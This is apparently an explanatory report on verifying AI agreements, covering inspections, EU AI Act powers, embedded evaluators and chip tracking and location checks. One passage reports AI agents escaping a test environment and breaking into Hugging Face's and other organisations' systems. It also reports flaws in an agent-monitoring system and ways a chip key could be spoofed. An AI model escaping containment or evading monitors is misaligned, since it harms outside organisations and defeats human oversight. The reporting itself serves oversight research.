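The operator may have had months to tamper with the equipment that all of these measurements depend on, so inspectors would examine seals, cameras and sensors, and trace the cables to see whether any bypassed the monitoring devices. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear facilities, where it relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could tell from a broken seal that somebody had opened a box, but an intact seal would not rule that out.

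Inspectors also cannot be sure what is inside a chip. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would have had difficulty finding the alteration. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment that two rival countries could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

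### Why short notice is not enough

Inspectors can sample the residues of chemical and nuclear work, as the IAEA did in North Korea, but a computation leaves little physical trace. An AI chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before, and the next job overwrites its memory. The finished model is a file that the operator can copy elsewhere and delete.

Under a strict cap, the run could also be over before the inspectors arrived, and surprise inspections would mostly find the chips doing something else. Scher and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, using 8-bit numbers, could reach their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. A site a tenth of the size would need about 28 hours, slightly more than the notice period. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the larger site would need nearly four months, so an inspection might well find the run still under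 way.

The evidence therefore has to exist before anyone suspects a violation. Cankaya proposes attaching small recording devices, called network taps, to the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. Each tap would continuously turn the traffic into hashes, which are short strings calculated from the data. If the data change, the hash changes, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the data or be able to reproduce them.

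Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes at random. The operator would then have to put the matching data into an isolated computer system inside its own building, where both countries' machines would rerun the work and check which model had been running and what it had been doing. The operator would fail the check if it had edited the data, because the hashes would no longer match, or if it had deleted the data, because it would have nothing to produce. The 24 hours' warning would therefore be of little use to it.

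The visit would still matter, because the hashes cover only the cables with taps on them. Inspectors would look for extra cables, hidden transmitters and swapped equipment, which are much easier to find in person than remotely. Visiting at short notice would make it hard to compute outside the records, which would already make it hard to lie about past computing.

Some mismatches would be innocent, since a cosmic ray can change a bit and the checking software can make mistakes. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting country treated every error as cheating, but violators would have little to fear if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate them, but leaves most of the procedure open.

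Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. The aim is equipment that engineers could build from existing parts and install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The longer estimate seems safer for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would have to assume that the other's intelligence services were attacking the system.

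Inspectors at an undeclared site would have no taps or trustworthy records, but they might not need them. Under the 16-chip limit, if they found a larger cluster outside a monitored facility, they would only have to count the chips to establish a violation. Counting would not be enough under a treaty that capped training but did not require operators to declare their chips, because the operator could claim that the chips had been used for something else, such as weather forecasting. Challenge inspections are therefore probably most useful at undeclared sites, where finding the hardware can be enough to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat them as a supplement to other methods, since someone must first work out where to look.

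### Would inspectors carry off the secrets?

The most valuable thing in a data centre may be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can fit on a few portable drives, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research or computing. Inspectors might also see training data, customers' messages or military work. A government would reasonably worry that a rival's inspectors had come to steal, and a company would worry that its competitors would benefit.

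Inspectors could make this worse by leaving to work for AI companies and taking what they had learned with them. The companies would want to hire the people best qualified to inspect a data centre, and could offer them much higher salaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that arms-control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Both draft treaties impose a duty of secrecy, which would help but would be difficult to enforce against a former inspector.

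An inspection would be safer if it let people see very little. Scher and colleagues would let officials examine training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened. At the most sensitive sites, they would allow more automated checks and less physical access. They acknowledge that countries might see these exceptions as unfair. A violator would also have a reason to call its illegal data centre sensitive.

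Several proposals would have a computing facility check the material instead of a person. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that both countries have verified and that can test material without revealing it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting country supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected country controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. The operator could load an entire model into the facility, which would output only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

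In Cankaya's design, each country's machines run the same check inside the operator's building, and nothing leaves until their answers agree. Cankaya thinks it is a mistake to look for computers that both sides trust, so the only parts both must trust are simple optical ones. A splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together so that each side receives the same signal, and an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no electronics. This approach seems more promising between rivals because nobody has to prove that a complicated chip contains no sabotage. But each country would have to let the other's computers into its data centres, which would take some persuading.

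Even this system could leak a little information. A dishonest machine could deliberately disagree, and the resulting failure would pass one bit to its owner, a single yes or no. A model of a trillion bytes contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way, but a few bits could answer a sensitive question, such as whether the army was using the data centre. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum failure rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

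Keeping the tests secret creates another problem, because the operator may suspect that a test it cannot see is a way of extracting information. Showing the operator the test, however, may allow it to prepare a model that passes. Baker and colleagues would keep the questions hidden but strictly limit the size of the answer. This protects the weights fairly well, but inspectors might learn that a model had failed without being able to find out why.

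Until such facilities exist, the draft by Scher and colleagues takes the cruder approach of making the operator turn off any chips that the technical body cannot tell are or aren't doing forbidden work. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the models and needs no new technology, but it would be extremely expensive for the operator, who would therefore have a strong reason to accept better monitoring once it was available.

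## What may regulators and outside evaluators inspect at an AI developer today?

Evidence of whether a developer kept a promise to test its models is in the models, the test results, internal messages and what the staff remember. An inspector would learn little about this from counting chips. Regulators in the European Union can now demand some of this evidence by law, while outsiders in the United States mostly see what the developer agrees to show them.

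### What can the European Commission demand?

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have the strictest duties. They must monitor these models after release, report serious incidents and have outside experts test the models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

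*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This takes fairly little effort, but the Commission gets only the company's own account of itself.

*Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office examine the model itself if the documents were not enough to establish compliance. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

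The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may ask for access to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which should make it harder for the company to discover the test questions.

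The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

Neither article gives officials the right to enter or search an office or question the staff. The Commission has such powers in competition cases, where its officials can arrive unannounced. Under Article 92, it must first write to the company, saying what it wants and by when.

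### What has the Commission done so far?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

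The companies were probably required to answer, but the letters were headed "Simple request for information", which gives a reluctant company room to argue otherwise. According to Mondaq, a different article lets companies ignore simple requests about certain AI systems, although the Commission can fine them for a false reply. Article 91 contains no such exception for models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets it as allowing fines for not responding.

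On 6 November the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Requesting documents cannot solve that problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

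The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on that reading, the Commission could not check a developer's promise to supervise an unreleased model until containment had failed.

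By late November the Commission was still asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, remove models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. The Commission may not have been ready to do so, since in September it was still building secure environments for testing the models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

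### Audits in the United States

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large developers every year from 2028. Like New START's yearly inspections, these audits can take place without an accusation of wrongdoing. But the company knows about them in advance, and their value will depend on which records the auditors can demand. California's register of AI auditors should make it easier to find an auditor, but registration does not give auditors access to a company.

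Under the voluntary White House accord, each company can pick its own external auditor. OpenAI has since said that its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI selected the assessors and negotiated their terms, and nobody has the authority to rule that the assessments fall short of the accord.

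### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Such access would be a big change from ordinary outside testing. When the non-profit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model remotely and signed a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post about the results.

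OpenAI had already tried something closer to embedding. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and its devices never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. According to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

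Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and also runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR looks more independent because, according to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, only access and free use of the models.

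METR also has a six-person team with employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a collection of comments from security companies, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He argues that the team would also get an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of its time keeping up with them.

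Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers. If the researchers had split those actions evenly and done nothing but read them for six eight-hour days, each would have had to read about two a minute.

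OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study how the models work internally, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

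These organisations are credible and do useful work, but they lack an employee's access, and none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

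In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi identifies a more basic gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers, recently dismissed by OpenAI, who regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals may make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor.

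### Who decides what the public learns?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October and feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

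Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. METR has worked with Anthropic before. Faculty, the one of the two that Anthropic pays, may well be new, in which case it would also need Anthropic's permission to publish.

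Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, are more precise. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This right is valuable, and it resembles the rule that a chemical inspection report must record how much access the inspectors received. Transluce is more tightly restricted because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

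Readers also need to know whether a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Under that rule, a developer would find it hard to hide a serious finding if the evaluator had seen the evidence.

### How close do these come to a challenge inspection?

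The table compares the arrangements available by early December 2026, so it omits Illinois's audits.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Notice | Access to model internals | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 request | EU law | Commission sets a deadline | Documents and information only | The company, for its own answer | The Commission |
| Article 92 evaluation | EU law | Commission sets a deadline | Up to employee level, including weights | Presumably the Commission | The Commission, and the company if it faces a fine |
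| White House accord's auditor | None | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | A committee of the company's board |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Voluntary | Agreed in advance | Employee-like access promised | Anthropic | Anthropic, which may have to approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Agreed in advance | Employee level | METR takes no fee | METR decides what to publish, according to Anthropic |
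| Apollo at OpenAI | Voluntary | Agreed in advance | Selected models and training data | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | OpenAI, and the public after any redactions |

An evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a challenge inspection. The company cannot lawfully refuse, an independent panel can prompt the investigation, and the Commission chooses the experts. But there are no surprise visits, and unless the case began with an alert from the panel, the company would normally have answered at least one request for documents before anyone asked to see the model. This delay does little harm when evaluators are testing what a model on sale can do, because the company could not easily delete it, but it matters more when they are investigating whether staff skipped a safety test and later altered the records.

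Embedded evaluators are better placed to find that out, because they spend weeks in the building and can hear about things they did not know to ask about. But they can go only where a company invites them, and a developer that intended to break its promises would presumably stop inviting them. The Commission could try to combine their experience with its own legal powers by appointing them to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. However, many of them will have had a recent contract with a developer, which would count against them under the Commission's independence rules.

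## How can an AI chip be traced from the factory to the data centre?

When inspectors count the chips in a data centre, they need an accurate registry to compare the count with. At present, outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips exist because chip companies do not consistently disclose their exact sales, according to *AI Chip Sales* by the research institute Epoch AI.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracing chips to registering data centres under a treaty. Only a few factories can make the chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find and a developer may be able to spread a training run over many small buildings. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

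### From silicon to scrap

A chip begins as a die, a small piece of silicon that a factory prints with circuits. Nvidia's dies come mainly from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the die to its memory, usually by a TSMC process called CoWoS, and the finished chip is then tested. A server maker builds the chips into machines, which reach a data centre directly or through a distributor. Years later the owner may sell the machines second-hand or scrap them.

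| Step | Who has a record now | What a registry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The factory and the company that ordered the dies | An identity for each working die and a count of the failures |
| Memory supply | The memory makers and their customers | The number of stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | A link between the die, its memory and the finished chip |
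| Testing | The testing plant and the chip's designer | A way to recognise the same chip later |
| Server assembly | The server maker | Which chips are in which machine |
| Distribution | Each seller and buyer, for their own deal | One continuous record of all the sales |
| Data centre | The operator | The chip's exact place, open to inspectors |
| Resale | The two parties, if they keep one | The new owner's name, and approval before the chip moves |
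| Scrapping | The last owner, if anyone | Proof of destruction |

Tracing is easiest at the factory, but even there a plant could hide working dies by reporting them as faulty, because some dies always fail. Suppose a plant makes a million dies and 20 per cent of them fail. If it reports 22 per cent, it can keep 20,000 working dies off the record. As finished H100s running at 50 per cent utilisation, these could reach the strictest proposed training cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 28 hours. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

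Memory deliveries offer a cross-check on chip production, since a die can do little until its memory is attached. If a design needs six stacks per chip and the memory makers have delivered six million stacks, the packaging plants should have produced about a million chips. If the registry lists only 950,000, someone has to account for the other 300,000 stacks. Because the memory usually comes from a different company, a cheat would have to falsify records at both companies.

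Records become much less complete after the first sale. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI notes that this customer can be a server maker rather than the company that will use the chips. The server maker knows the next buyer, and a distributor may know the one after that, but no one is required to combine these records.

The exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment, but their customs figures can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap suggests smuggling, but customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying the same goods differently.

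A registry would apply ordinary stock-keeping to each site:

chips that should be there = chips at the last count + arrivals − approved departures − certified scrappings

Even a rough count can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to news reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the remaining 50,000 or so went to China. Under the 90-day updates proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the company would have had to explain the gap even if journalists had not found it.

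Accurate records of scrapping matter more for a registry than for estimates of the total stock of chips, because a chip that its owner has falsely reported as scrapped still works and nobody will be looking for it. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which is reasonable because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the stock.

### Why tracing looks feasible

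TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's packaging process has no alternative at a comparable scale, and that only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. A leading AI chip therefore depends on a few companies, none of them headquartered in mainland China.

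Koopmanschap and Barten think three measures would be enough to keep new chips under control today. Officials would track each chip from the factory until a monitored data centre installed it, presume that any transfer outside the agreement was forbidden, and stop production at any factory they could not track. If these measures failed, governments could probably halt all production, but this would be so expensive that companies might doubt the threat except in an emergency. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measures are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections to them.

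Six of the eight proposals in the survey would track chip production, but only two of those would also send inspectors into the factories. The other four would presumably have to rely more on the manufacturers' own figures, which would not reveal the false failure rate in the example above.

New Chinese production would weaken the system most. Huawei designs its own AI chips, and Chinese factories can make them without ASML's most advanced machines, so inspectors could not find every plant from a list of ASML's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is memory, and if it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030 as Chinese factories expand, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to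 four years behind.

Whether a few per cent matters depends on the cap. A small untracked supply would be a modest danger at first under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but almost any untracked production would be enough to break a cap of 10²⁴, which about 780 H100s could reach in a month. Huawei's chips had also already overtaken Nvidia's as China's leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

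These factories are not secret, so the remedy is mostly political, and China would have to let inspectors in. Secret factories are a more distant problem, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could hide a plant capable of making frontier AI chips today. Hiding a plant would become more practical if simpler chips became good enough to violate a lower cap, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied. That seems right for a factory built from scratch, but less clearly right for a known plant that made a few AI chips among millions of ordinary ones.

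### Serial numbers and secret keys

The registry needs a way to match each entry to a physical chip. A serial number printed on a label is cheap, works on chips already in use, and lets an inspector check a machine that is switched off. The inspector can use the number to look up an entry, but it doesn't prove that the chip is the one registered, because anyone can copy a label or move it to another chip, as smugglers have allegedly done.

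A secret key built into the silicon is harder to copy. The manufacturer gives each chip two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the chip and a public key that goes into the registry. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip uses its private key to calculate a reply called a signature, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced it. The number has to be new each time, or a cheat could record an old reply and play it back.

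A correct reply shows that the registered chip is switched on, unless someone has extracted its key and is using it to reply from another device. The reply does not show who is using the chip or what it has computed. To show where the chip is, inspectors would also need to time the signals it sends. If there is no reply, the chip might be in a smuggler's warehouse or turned off for repairs.

Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer, which would then respond as if it were the chip while the real chip was used elsewhere. Researchers have often broken chipmakers' security features, so under a treaty the United States and China should probably each assume that the other could do this to some chips. Inspectors could make such a substitution less useful by visiting and running a heavy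 calculation on the device, since an ordinary computer would have to match the chip's speed to pass.

Key checks also cannot reveal chips that the factory never registered. If a plant secretly made 20,000 extra chips, every registered chip would still pass the check. Key checks are most useful once the factory count is accurate. For chips already in service, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside the chip to answer the checks, but somebody would have to attach it securely so that the owner couldn't remove the chip and keep the processor to answer for it.

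### How much of the world's stock can anyone account for?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 to work out how much of the existing stock a registry would have to find. They refer to 20.2 million chips, but the figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent only if the 20.2 million is in the same unit.

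| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| **Total** | **20.2 million** | |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, on Epoch AI's figures, so a registry could cover most of it with five declarations. The owners in the last row would take far more work to register. Epoch AI lists at least dozens of smaller cloud companies there, along with government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Most of these owners are presumably easy to contact but have not yet been counted.

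Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. The other 17 million are not necessarily hidden, since the search covered only large data centres that could be confirmed from public sources. A government that could demand records would locate far more.

Epoch AI matched the 15.7 million H100-equivalents "traced to an owner" mostly by dividing the chipmakers' estimated sales among their customers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates of each customer's share, rather than by following chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further research would leave around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of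 the stock held by other owners by about the same amount. An estimate that can be wrong by this much is useful for judging the size of the problem, but could hardly support an accusation.

An undetected cluster of a million H100-equivalents, running at 50 per cent utilisation, would reach the 10²⁴ cap in about 34 minutes and the 10²⁷ cap in just over 23 days.

The table's figure of 1.12 million for China is too low because it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of these are presumably counted under other owners. Moving all 660,000 to the Chinese row would raise China's share to nearly 9 per cent and cut the row for other owners to 2.7 million.

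A newer estimate is consistent with this. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. These figures measure where the chips went, while the table measures who owns them, so they need not match exactly.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the entire stock at the end of 2025. This growth is a reason to start a registry soon, even an incomplete one. If sales keep growing at anything like this rate, the chips the registry missed at the start will soon be a small share of the total, although they could still be used to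 break a low cap just as easily.

### A correct record of a false customer

Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. The United States had put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019, so Huawei had good reason to conceal that it was the buyer.

If the allegation is true, TSMC's records could have been accurate about the design, quantity, delivery date and the company that placed the order, and still have led an investigator to the wrong owner. Serial numbers and secret keys would not have helped, because the chips were genuine and went to the customer on the invoice. A registry based on the invoice would have listed the front company.

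To catch a front company, the registry would have to keep following the chips after delivery. The company would need to name the packaging plant, the server maker and the data centre, and inspectors could visit each. It could lie at every step, but each lie would need another accomplice or building. Officials could also investigate who controls a buyer, and refuse to release a large order until the buyer showed that it had the space and electricity to use the chips. These checks would also slow down honest new companies, so they make most sense for large orders from buyers without a history. A front company could avoid them by splitting its purchases among several companies, unless the registry added up orders from companies with the same owner.

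### Renting the chips instead

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips over the internet, so the user of a chip may be in a different country from the chip itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI, so a registry of chip owners would list much of it under their suppliers' names. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but cautioned that this did not determine who used the supercomputers.

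A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip can often rent one abroad. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit this, subject to restrictions on the final use and checks against sanctions lists. Renting does not divert the chip, and its registry entry remains correct.

CSIS proposes requiring cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks must, and to monitor high-risk work. But only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include such customer checks. Five would require reports on compute use, which could partly substitute for these checks if the reports named the customer.

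A registry could also treat a large rental as a transfer. If a customer rented 1,000 H100s for a month, enough to break the strictest cap, the cloud company would have to enter the customer's name as it would for a sale. The customer could instead rent 250 chips from each of four companies and try to train one model across them. This would probably be slower, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. Each company would see only a modest order, so somebody would have to combine the four companies' customer records to find the total. Competitors are unlikely to share those records unless the law requires it.

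## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip registry records where each chip should be, but it relies mostly on what owners report. Location verification is a separate check that the chip is there. The leading proposal measures how long the chip takes to answer a message sent over a network. It doesn't use GPS because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

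### Timing the reply

The check needs a landmark server, which is a computer that the verifier trusts, in a known location. The server sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector would when checking its key, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, and the time covers the journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

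A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the server.

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Malaysia, and one of them answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. But the chip could still be in Singapore, which is only about 300 km away. To rule out Singapore as well, the server would need a reply in less than 3 milliseconds.

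Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius, so the circle always extends past an honest chip's true location. A cautious verifier could calculate the radius using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which no signal can exceed. The circle around Kuala Lumpur would then have a radius of 750 km, still far too small to include Shenzhen.

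Added delay can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence. A quick reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but a slow reply to a server in Hong Kong does not show that the chip is outside China. A workable rule would therefore require proof that each chip is in a permitted location. A slow reply would count as a failed check, not as proof of smuggling, and the owner would have to explain it.

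With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and find where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that compares the delays with past measurements from each server and picks the most likely location. This should locate a chip more precisely, but it assumes that nobody has added delay. The circles are probably better for enforcement, because added delay can only make them larger.

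The size of the circle depends largely on how close the nearest server is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km, because many servers were nearby, but an older V100 only to within 298 km. The paper identified each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a secret key, but the timing works the same way. Either distance would be enough to tell Malaysia from China. To confirm that a data centre 50 km from a border is on the correct side, though, the server would have to be on the site or very near it, and the reply would have to arrive within half a millisecond.

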